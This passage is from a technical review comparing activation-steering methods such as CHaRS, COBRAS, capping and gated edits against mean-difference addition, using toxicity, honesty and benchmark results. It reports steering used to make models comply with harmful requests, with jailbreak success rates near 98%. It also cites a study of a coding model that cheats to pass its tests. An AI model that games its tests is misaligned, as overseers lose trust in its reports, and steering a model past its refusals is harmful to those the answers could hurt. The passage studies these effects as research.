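4. While the model writes, add $\alpha\sum_i w_i(h)\,D_i$ to each activation $h$. The weight $w_i(h)$ is proportional to $p_i\,e^{-\lVert h-a_i\rVert^2/(\sigma m)}$, where $m$ is the median squared distance from $h$ to the source averages, and the weights sum to 1.

In step 2, the first term favors pairs of nearby clusters, and the second, an entropy term, spreads each source cluster over several targets. A small $\varepsilon$ gives each source cluster one or two targets, and a large one spreads it over more. In step 4, $\sigma$ determines how much extra weight the clusters nearest an activation get.

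Within each pair of clusters, the edit is a plain shift, which assumes both clusters have the same spread. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own spread along every coordinate and found no improvement.

### Jailbreaking against addition, toxicity against Linear-AcT

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with mean-difference addition on jailbreaking, where steering makes a model comply with harmful requests. They fitted both methods to 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts and tested them on another 104 harmful ones. The last three columns give the average of five short tests of general ability.

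| Model | Success, addition | Success, CHaRS | Ability, unsteered | Ability, addition | Ability, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.3% | 98.1% | 71.1 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 66.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.0% | 79.8% | 60.8 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.4% | 95.2% | 66.1 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.3% | 95.2% | 70.3 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.2% | 95.2% | 73.9 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
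| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 89.4% | 76.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

CHaRS steered somewhat better than addition and did about the same damage. It succeeded on one to seven more prompts. Both methods lowered general ability by between 5 and 20 points, and the difference between them was always less than one point.

Part of this gain may come from how the number of clusters was chosen. On Qwen2.5 3B, success rose and fell without a clear trend as that number changed, and the table's result equals the best one found. Choosing the best of several settings on 104 prompts can add a few successes by luck. Makarov also cites a later paper by some of the same researchers, in which CHaRS beats addition by only about one percentage point on jailbreaking.

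Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on toxicity, but not with addition. This omission matters because Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding the mean difference at many layers reduced toxicity as much as Linear-AcT did.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 2.93% | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| with Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 51.8 |
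| with CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 4.80% | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| with Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 64.6 |
| with CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 3.43% | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| with Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| with CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 73.4 |

CHaRS removed more toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models, but it also had higher perplexity and a lower MMLU score on each. On Gemma it lost 2.3 points of MMLU accuracy, compared with 1.3 for Linear-AcT. The paper nonetheless concludes that CHaRS did not hurt general language ability relative to Linear-AcT. Each method was tested at only one setting, so CHaRS could simply be the stronger edit.

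### Why the average push equals the mean difference

Makarov proved that the displacements in step 3, averaged with the cluster sizes as weights, always equal the mean difference:

$$\sum_i p_i D_i \;=\; \sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i \;=\; \sum_j q_j b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i \;=\; \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The first step substitutes the definition of $D_i$, and the factor $p_i$ cancels. The second uses the plan's column sums, which are $q_j$. The third holds because the average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the whole set. The final expression doesn't contain the plan, so the result holds for every plan with the right row and column sums, however badly it pairs the clusters.

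Suppose an activation is a single number. 75% of the source activations are at 0 and 25% are at 4, so their mean is 1. 75% of the target activations are at 5 and 25% are at 13, so their mean is 7 and the mean difference is 6. A sharp plan pairs 0 with 5 and 4 with 13, while a fully blurred plan sends both source clusters to the target mean.

| Plan | Push for the cluster at 0 | Push for the cluster at 4 | Average by cluster size | Token with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
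|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8.6 |
| Blurred | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3.4 |

A token whose weights equal the cluster sizes, 0.75 and 0.25, gets a push of 6 under either plan, exactly as with addition. The token in the last column belongs mostly to the smaller cluster, so its push depends on the plan. In general, a token's push differs from the mean difference by

$$\sum_i \bigl(w_i(h) - p_i\bigr)\,D_i$$

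CHaRS can therefore behave differently from addition only where the weights $w_i(h)$ depart from the cluster sizes, and for toxicity they barely do. The CHaRS paper doesn't state its settings for that task, so Makarov took them from the released code. The code computes one average activation per comment and sorts these averages into four clusters, but then applies the map to single tokens. Averages of whole comments lie close together and far from any single token, so a typical token is almost equally far from all four clusters. The average push differed from the mean difference by at most 2.7% of its length.

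The identity may also explain an ablation result. On Qwen2.5 7B with five clusters, Abdullaev and colleagues reported a jailbreak success rate of 95.2% with the transport plan, 76.9% when they paired each cluster with its nearest target, and 42.3% with a uniform pairing. Nearest-target pairing can leave out some target clusters, which breaks the condition on the columns. The average displacement then no longer has to equal the mean difference, and this error may explain the lower success rate. Five was also the best number of clusters for the transport plan. With its own best number, nearest-target pairing reached 94.2%, one fewer successful jailbreak than the transport plan.

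### Eight equivalence tests

Even a small difference in the push can change which word a model picks, so Makarov also compared the generated text. He used the models Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B, and fitted each map to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments. The models then continued 3,000 toxic prompts by up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. He scored the toxicity of the continuations with the classifier toxic-bert and measured their perplexity with an unrelated model, Qwen2.5 1.5B.

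For the main comparison, he ran the original CHaRS code against Mean-AcT, which adds the mean difference at every layer. He counted the two as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their relative difference stayed within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. He fixed these margins before the run but didn't register them publicly. The table gives CHaRS's results relative to Mean-AcT's, with the confidence intervals in parentheses.

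| Model | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

All eight intervals lie within the margins. The original paper reported 21% lower toxicity with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT on this Gemma model, and an advantage of that size over addition would have failed the equivalence test. Steering a single layer gave a similar result. At strength 2, CHaRS and addition produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

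These results cover two small models and one behavior. Makarov fitted each method only once, so the intervals don't include the variation between fits. In his tests, steering every layer of Gemma raised the perplexity of human-written text by 24% to 26%, far more than published experiments found on Wikipedia text, so his setup may differ from the original.

The equivalence also depends on fitting the clusters to comment averages. When Makarov fitted them to the last token of each comment, with the same settings, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than last-token addition on Granite at strength 3. The difference on Gemma was not significant. Abdullaev and colleagues also used last tokens for jailbreaking, so their gains there could be real.

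### A clustered map that beats addition

A clustered map differs from addition only if its weights differ from the cluster sizes. Makarov achieved this by fitting the map to single tokens, about 30,000 per set, with 32 clusters and a sharp plan. He also lowered $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1. At $\sigma = 1$, the distance term can favor one of the nearer clusters over another by a factor of at most 2.7, while at 0.1 the limit is about 22,000. He calls the result the selective map and applies it at one layer.

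The table compares the selective map with addition at that layer. It also includes a control map that gives nearly every token the same push.

| Difference from addition | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective map: toxicity at equal strength | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Selective map: perplexity at equal toxicity | −3.4% | −7.2% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
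| Control map: toxicity at equal strength | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |
| Control map: perplexity at equal toxicity | −1.8% | −2.0% | −2.2% | −7.5% |

The selective map left 37% to 39% less toxicity than addition on Gemma at strength 3, and 51% to 61% less on Granite, across three random starts of the clustering. At equal strength it was somewhat less fluent, with a median perplexity 17% higher on Granite. But addition needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to remove as much toxicity, and at those strengths it was less fluent than the map.

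These percentages are relative to the small amount of toxicity that remains after addition. Toxic-bert scored about 465 of Gemma's 3,000 unsteered continuations and 615 of Granite's at 0.5 or higher. Addition at strength 3 reduced these counts to 50 and 128, and the selective map reduced them to 26 and 30. At strength 1, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

The benefit therefore appears only at strengths where steering already raises perplexity substantially. On harmless prompts at strength 3, addition raised perplexity by 23% on Gemma and 28% on Granite, while the selective map raised it by 25% and 37%. However, when Makarov raised the strength of addition until it removed as much toxicity as the selective map at strength 2, addition damaged the harmless continuations more.

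The toxicity scores could also be biased in favor of the selective map, because toxic-bert learned from the same kind of comments as the map. Makarov checked the results with two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and the other on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech. The advantage held on Granite with both. On Gemma, it held with the tweet classifier only at strength 3, where the reduction was 9%. The 21% reduction there with the ToxiGen classifier was not statistically significant. Makarov had also chosen the map's settings partly from pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts.

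The control map's results cast doubt on whether tokens need different pushes at all. It uses the same clusters and plan as the selective map, but weights all clusters almost equally, regardless of size. In the numerical example, equal weights give every token a push of 7 under the sharp plan, instead of 6. The control is therefore close to adding a single vector that is slightly longer than the mean difference and slightly different in direction. It still left about 30% less toxicity than addition at strength 3. The selective map clearly removed more toxicity than the control on Granite, but not on Gemma. Makarov didn't test adding the selective map's average push to every token, which would be a useful further comparison.

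The clusters don't match the motivation for CHaRS either, because they mostly group words by their role in a sentence rather than by kind of toxic comment. The largest clusters contain common words such as articles and prepositions, and the ones with the longest displacements contain profanity and slurs.

The selective map also needs a sharp plan. With the blurred plan from the CHaRS code and no other change, the text broke into repeated fragments at strength 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from about 0.9 to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. Gemma's perplexity still improved, from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3, because repetition is easy to predict. The numerical example suggests why the text broke down. If each activation follows only its own cluster, the blurred plan at strength 1 moves both clusters to 7, which erases the difference between them. At strength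 3 it moves them to 21 and 13, which reverses their order. Makarov gives a similar geometric explanation but hasn't tested it.

The selective map kept its advantage over addition after Makarov compressed the models' weights to eight and four bits.

### COBRAS and transport on a sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) combines a transport plan with rotation. Its method, COBRAS, scales every activation to length 1, which places it on a sphere, and fits a plan between individual examples of unwanted and wanted behavior. For a new activation, it averages the directions toward the wanted examples and subtracts the average of the directions toward the unwanted ones. Examples closer to the activation get more weight, and the plan adjusts these weights. COBRAS then moves the activation along the sphere in several small steps,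 recalculating the direction at each one, and restores its original length at the end.

The total distance it moves is

$$T\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa c}}\cdot g\cdot\theta$$

where $T$ is the strength, $\theta$ the angle between the activation and the mean difference, and $c$ the cosine of that angle. The fraction makes the edit smaller for activations that already point the right way, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply. The gate $g$ depends on the prompt. It is 1 for prompts that resemble the fitting examples and falls to 0 for those that resemble them least. Makarov's identity doesn't apply here, because COBRAS sets the length of each move separately from its direction.

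Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with contrastive activation addition and six other methods. In the table, helpfulness is the share of answers that scored higher than the unsteered model's, and truthfulness is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Informative | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
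| Falcon 7B, unsteered | 50.0% | 29.1 | 96.5% | 0.255 | 15.4 |
| with addition | 49.9% | 37.9 | 95.4% | 0.076 | 75.6 |
| with COBRAS | 52.8% | 40.3 | 93.4% | 0.138 | 15.3 |
| Mistral 7B, unsteered | 50.0% | 36.9 | 94.8% | 0.207 | 18.5 |
| with addition | 53.7% | 63.2 | 88.2% | 0.167 | 18.9 |
| with COBRAS | 57.1% | 66.4 | 80.3% | 0.096 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 50.0% | 43.0 | 97.6% | 0.218 | 18.6 |
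| with addition | 50.9% | 61.0 | 92.6% | 0.152 | 19.6 |
| with COBRAS | 59.7% | 68.1 | 84.9% | 0.107 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 50.0% | 64.8 | 86.4% | 0.194 | 22.2 |
| with addition | 50.0% | 67.7 | 86.4% | 0.119 | 28.2 |
| with COBRAS | 51.9% | 69.7 | 86.0% | 0.114 | 23.8 |

COBRAS did better than addition on the target behavior in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The best evidence that it also does less damage comes from Qwen, where the two methods left about the same toxicity but addition raised perplexity by 6.1 and COBRAS by 1.6. On Falcon, addition removed more toxicity but produced very improbable text, so a lower strength would have been a fairer baseline. On Mistral and Llama, COBRAS removed more toxicity at a slightly higher perplexity, and the table can't show whether addition would have done as well at a higher strength. COBRAS also made more answers uninformative on those two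 models.

All of these figures come from the developers of COBRAS. Makarov cites the method but didn't run it, so his experiments don't provide an independent check.

The gate is useful without the rest of the method. Dalili and colleagues fitted COBRAS, addition and two other methods to TruthfulQA on Llama 3.1 8B, and gave all four a simpler gate based on the distance to the nearest unwanted examples. With this gate, every method, including plain addition, kept its MMLU and GSM8K accuracy close to the unsteered level but lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on the truthfulness score. Protecting unrelated tasks therefore doesn't require transport or spherical geometry. COBRAS still had the highest truthfulness score, but it led Spherical Steering by only 1.9 points, down from 4.6 in the main comparison.

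COBRAS also slows generation, with an overhead of 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and only two steps reduced the overhead to 7% but lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 points.

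## Capping and other threshold-based edits against constant addition

The simple gate in the COBRAS experiments switched steering off for unrelated prompts. Threshold-based edits are similarly switched on or off, but separately for each token. The best known is activation capping, $h' = h - a\,\min(h\cdot a - t,\ 0)$. If a token's component along the unit steering direction $a$ is below the threshold $t$, capping raises it to $t$; otherwise it changes nothing.

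Herbster and colleagues tested two other threshold edits against addition. The target edit moves every token below the threshold to one fixed point, and the mirror edit reflects those tokens across the threshold. The table shows where three tokens end up if the threshold is 2 and the target is 6.

| Edit | Token at 0.5 | Token at 1.9 | Token at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
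| Capping | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Target edit | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mirror edit, strength 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

All four edits move activations along the same direction and differ only in how far they move them at each token. If capping does less damage than addition with the same direction and layers, the reason must be how it distributes that movement across tokens.

### Capping on the Assistant Axis

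Lu and colleagues call their direction the Assistant Axis. To compute its role-play end, they wrote prompts for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They used a judge model to select the answers in which the model fully played the role, averaged the activations from those answers for each role, and then averaged the results across roles.

They then tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the components in 912,000 answers, and various ranges of layers. The best combination was the 25th percentile at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping was useful only when they applied it at several layers at once.

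It is unclear how selective this threshold is. On a plain reading, a quarter of the calibration answers fall below it. But Lu and colleagues also note that the threshold is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, which should score higher on this axis than most role-play. The two statements would be consistent if Lu and colleagues had counted percentiles from the assistant end, which would put three quarters of the calibration answers below the threshold. Either way, a threshold near the assistant's average would also edit many ordinary answers, though most of those edits should be small.

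The main safety test used 1,100 prompts that cast the model as a character willing to help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, though Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the research. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the models studied, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of 26% to 35%.

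Lu and colleagues found no loss of capability on four tests:

- IFEval, with 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 1,400 questions
- GSM8K, with 1,000 mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, with 171 problems on emotional intelligence

They chose the threshold and layers by adding up the percentage losses on these same tests, so a gain on one test could offset a loss on another. They then checked the chosen setting in a few replayed conversations, but that doesn't replace capability tests on new questions, since many of the settings that Raj selected failed their capability limits on new questions. The software also affects scores, which fell by 2% to 3% when Lu and colleagues switched to a faster program for running the models. That drop is as large as many of the differences between steering methods.

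These experiments don't show that capping does less damage than addition, because the capability tests compare capped models only with unsteered ones. Anthropic writes that constantly steering models "risks hurting their capabilities" but gives no measurement. Lu and colleagues did test constant addition on the jailbreak prompts, where it also reduced harmful responses significantly, but the two methods' results aren't directly comparable because addition edited one middle layer while capping edited 8 or 16 later ones.

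A threshold that suits one kind of text may also be wrong for another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* measured the default state of Qwen3 32B in 31 languages and found that only the English one lay above the threshold calibrated on English. Capping would therefore raise the default state in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with the least text on the web. The study measured average positions and didn't test whether capping makes the answers worse, and capability tests in English couldn't detect such damage in other languages.

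### Two threshold edits compared with addition

Herbster and colleagues directly compare threshold-based edits with constant addition, which the Assistant Axis work does not. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to hide a mistake or to treat distressed users coldly, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. The methods shared a steering direction taken from a classifier, which also set the boundary for the threshold-based edits. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 100.

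The table gives the scores at each method's chosen setting, with changes in MMLU accuracy for Llama in percentage points.

| Model and measure | Good prompt | Bad prompt | Addition | Target edit | Mirror edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, MMLU when steered toward honesty | | | −13 | −16 | −3 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Llama, MMLU when steered toward compassion | | | −7 | −4 | 0 |
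| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

The threshold edits did better than addition in the compassion experiments. On Qwen, both edits restored more compassion than addition and stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model's MMLU accuracy, while addition reduced accuracy. On Llama, the target edit restored nearly as much compassion as addition, with about half the MMLU loss. Llama's scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which test open-ended answers, fell under addition but stayed close to the unsteered model's under the threshold edits.

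The honesty results don't support a general advantage for threshold edits. On Llama, the mirror edit did little damage but also steered less. The target edit matched addition on honesty but lost slightly more on MMLU. On Qwen, addition restored far more honesty than either threshold edit. Honest and dishonest answers overlap more in Qwen's activations, so the threshold edits probably left unchanged many tokens that needed steering.

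The target edit's large loss on Llama came from needless edits. Neutral text, such as MMLU questions, fell near or below the honesty boundary. The classifier had seen only honest and dishonest answers, so nothing in its training placed neutral text on the honest side. The target edit then moved every neutral token below the boundary all the way to the target, which at the chosen setting lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. (These are standard deviations of whole-answer averages, which vary much less than single tokens.)

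The mirror edit used the same boundary, so it also edited neutral tokens. It lost only 3 points because it barely moves a token just below the boundary. In the example above, it moves the token from 1.9 to 2.1, while the target edit moves it to 6. On Qwen, the target edit lost only about 0.6 points when steering toward honesty, which suggests the problem was where Llama's boundary lay relative to neutral text.

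Herbster and colleagues later tested a third behavior, toxicity, which they hadn't used to develop the methods. On Llama, addition raised the non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, compared with 83 for the target edit and 79 for the mirror edit. They also used AlpacaEval to compare the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary instructions, where a 50% win rate means no loss. The threshold edits won 44% to 53% of the time across all strengths. Addition won 37% at strength 1 and only 6% at strength 3, the strength used to restore non-toxic answers. That gap is too large to dismiss, although the win rates come from layer 29 and the toxicity scores from layer 26, so they don't describe exactly the same edit.

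That gap appeared on requests that needed no steering. The steered answers differed much less, with coherence scores of 90.5 for addition, 93.9 for the target edit and 91.4 for the mirror edit.

The steered text showed more damage in long conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated distressed user, Llama's answers became less coherent under addition but not under the threshold edits. The share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% under addition but stayed stable under the mirror edit. In five-turn honesty conversations, answers stayed coherent under all three methods, but those produced under addition repeated more from earlier turns. One likely reason is that addition pushes an already compassionate answer as hard as a cold one, whereas a threshold edit stops pushing once an activation has crossed the boundary.

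How well steering works also depends on which tokens are edited. All the results above come from editing both the prompt and the answer. When Herbster and colleagues edited only the tokens Llama generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42 under the three methods. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from weakening the bad instructions as the model read them.

### One gate for addition and transport

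A more direct way to test selectivity is to add the same gate to several edits. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this with

$$h \leftarrow (1-g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

where $T$ is any steering edit and $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each token. For addition, $T(h) = h + \lambda v$, and the formula simplifies to

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,g(h)\,v$$

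This is ordinary addition with a separate strength for each token. The gate $g$ is a per-layer classifier trained to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. Using neutral text as the class to leave unedited addresses the weakness that made the honesty boundary fail on Llama.

They added this gate to mean-difference addition, to ITI (which adds a vector taken from a classifier) and to LinEAS, the jointly trained transport map. For each method, they report the lowest toxicity it reached without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. The table gives the toxicity of the continuations as a percentage.

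| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Addition with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI with gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate reduced the remaining toxicity in every case, by 18% to 65%. Addition with the gate also beat LinEAS without it on all three models. So if a gated transport map outperforms ungated addition, the improvement could easily be due to the gate rather than the map.

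The choice of edit still matters when both edits are gated. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, gated LinEAS left less than half as much toxicity as gated addition, with similar damage to the output. It also did better on Gemma, though with higher perplexity (15.5 versus 14.8). On Qwen2.5 7B, gated addition did better. The gate therefore explains much of the improvement over plain addition, but neither gated edit was consistently better.

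A gate can also make steering worse. CAST, an earlier method that makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, left Gemma's toxicity at 14.1%, about three times the level with ungated addition. On Qwen2.5 7B, CAST did better than ungated addition, with toxicity at 11.1% compared with 14.2%.

Gated edits worked best at more than their normal full strength. The steering maps come from sentence averages, which mix a few toxic words with many ordinary ones. If a third of the tokens in a toxic sentence are toxic, the averages for toxic and non-toxic sentences differ by only a third of the distance between toxic and ordinary tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that toxic and non-toxic tokens were 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages. A gated edit can apply the larger push only where it is needed.

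The gate doesn't make the edit itself less damaging, however. Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy are both measured on mostly neutral text, where the gate should be nearly closed, so they barely measure damage to the text it does edit. In a separate demonstration, the researchers steered Qwen and Gemma models away from bananas. For an unrelated story prompt, ungated addition drifted into computer code, while gated addition stayed with the story. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, gated addition went off topic and wrote about file names, while gated LinEAS continued with apples and pears. These are single examples, but they show that damage can return once the gate opens.

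### How much selectivity explains

Much of this evidence fits the explanation that threshold methods do better because they leave most tokens alone. Addition did the most damage on text that needed no steering, the target edit failed when its boundary was in the wrong place, and a gate improved addition without changing the steering direction. In the COBRAS experiments, too, a simple gate kept addition's scores on unrelated tests close to those of the unsteered model.

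*Why Steering Works* (2026) instead attributes the loss of capability to activations leaving the region that the model learned to use in training, which is close to the argument for transport maps. Both explanations account for why a closed gate protects neutral text, since it leaves activations unchanged. They differ on the tokens that a method does edit. If only the number of edited tokens mattered, a very large push on a few tokens would be harmless, but such a push could still move activations out of the learned region.

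The honesty results on Llama suggest that the size of the push matters as well. The target edit lost 16 points on MMLU and the mirror edit lost 3, although both used the same boundary. The target edit also produced more honesty, so this isn't a comparison at equal effect. Still, it suggests that the gate determines which tokens can be damaged and the size of the push determines how much.

A control that adds a fixed vector only to tokens below the boundary would separate the effect of the condition from the effect of push size, because it would differ from the threshold edits only in how far it pushes each token. Herbster and colleagues didn't include this control. The results with *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* suggest it would preserve much of the capability that constant addition loses, but they come from smaller models and a different behavior.

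Selective edits should help most when the unwanted behavior is brief. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) study a coding model that sometimes cheats to pass its tests. They noticed that its activations fluctuated strongly along the cheating direction shortly before it mentioned or carried out a cheat, so they capped the peaks. They report that this significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of coherence or capability.

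They also report that capping changes activations less than uniform addition does. That is almost guaranteed when few tokens cross the threshold, so it isn't separate evidence that capping damages the text less. They also used optimization to train some of their steering vectors, one for capping and another for addition. Any difference between capping and addition in those cases would reflect the vector as well as the edit.

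### When every token has to change

When the goal is a behavior that the model hardly ever shows, nearly every token may start below the threshold, and capping moves each one to $t$. Write $p$ for a token's component before the edit, $\bar p$ for its average and $\sigma^2$ for its variance. The average squared distance that capping moves an activation is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(t-p)^2\right] = (t-\bar p)^2 + \sigma^2$$

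Addition with $\alpha = t - \bar p$ reaches the same average component as capping, and its average squared distance is only $(t-\bar p)^2$. With an average of 0, a standard deviation of 2 and a threshold of 6, the average squared distance is 40 for capping and 36 for addition. In this case, capping moves activations further and also erases their differences along the steering direction. However, it leaves no token below the threshold, while addition leaves about half of them below it if the components are spread symmetrically.

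No experiment described here tests this case cleanly. The closest is steering toward compassion, because a prompt that demands coldness probably puts most of the answer's tokens on the wrong side of the boundary. On Qwen, Herbster and colleagues found a coherence score of 95 for all three edits. On Llama, coherence was 87 for addition, 91 for the target edit and 95 for the mirror edit. Compassion fell from 78 to 75 to 71 across the same edits, so weaker steering may account for part of the difference in coherence.

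## Benchmarks that run many methods under one protocol

In most of the comparisons so far, the people who developed one method also chose and tuned its competitors. A benchmark runs every method on the same models, training examples and tests, which makes a weak baseline less likely. AxBench and SteerScope also include prompting, because anyone who wants a behavior can first try asking the model for it.

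### Prompting ahead in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. For each concept, they collected 72 texts that contain it and 72 that don't. They then used each method to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions, and a judge model gave each answer the harmonic-mean score from 0 to 2. To set the steering strength, they tried 14 values on ten instructions per concept, chose the value that scored best on five and reported its score on the other five.

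| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds an instruction that another language model wrote | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | trains a small edit of the activations at several layers | 0.741 |
| LoRA | trains a small change to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | adds a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference addition | adds the difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | adds the vector of one feature | 0.165 |
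| PCA | adds the direction in which texts with the concept vary most | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | adds the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 |

Mean-difference addition came second among the methods that add a single vector, but it scored less than half as high as ReFT-r1 and about a quarter as high as prompting. The gap to prompting grew with model size because prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while addition stayed at about 0.24.

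The last five methods in the table all steer by adding a vector and differ only in how they find it, yet their scores range from 0.10 to 0.54. A direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly. The linear probe detected the concepts as reliably as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well. ReFT-r1 jointly trains its vector to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example texts. When Wu and colleagues raised the steering strength, every vector method produced less relevant answers, but ReFT-r1 expressed the concept most clearly at any given level of relevance.

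### Learned vectors and gates

Later methods came closer to matching prompting, mostly by training the edit on the text it produces or on the effect of a prompt. RePS learns a vector from pairs of better and worse answers. HyperSteer trains a separate network that turns a written description of the concept into a steering vector. FLAS also starts from a description, but its network moves the activation in several steps along a path that can curve.

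PSR, the gated method from Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), learns to imitate what a steering prompt does to the activations. Its all-layer version, A-PSR, outscored prompting on both models at the layer-20 AxBench settings. In the paper's breakdown, the gain came from clearer expression of the concept. The smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant.

Choosing features better can improve results without changing the type of edit. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure chose and labeled the features. The low score for sparse autoencoders in the table is therefore partly due to the choice of features.

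### SteerScope's comparison with prompting

AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to look at more of it. They ran 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with the AxBench concepts, and scored them on 15 metrics. One is how clearly the concept appears, and eleven measure damage:

- relevance and fluency, as marked by the judge
- accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tasks) and easy mathematics problems
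- compliance with exact formatting instructions
- two measures of social bias
- the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses

The other three metrics cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples.

Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more clearly than the main prompting baseline also had a larger average loss across the eleven damage measures. At its selected strength, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with an average loss of 11 percentage points, and by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average loss of 12 percentage points.

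No steering method had both a stronger effect than the prompt and less damage. This doesn't make prompting better than steering at every level of behavior. The prompt is a single point on the plot, and some steering methods reach a stronger effect. Weak steering can also do less damage than the prompt, though it has less effect.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this result depends on the equal weights by drawing a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. They counted how often the prompt remained unbeaten, meaning that no other method, at any strength, both expressed the concept more and did less damage. The other methods included fine-tuning and a simpler prompt.

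| Kind of weights | Prompt unbeaten, Gemma 2 2B | Prompt unbeaten, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most of the weight on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

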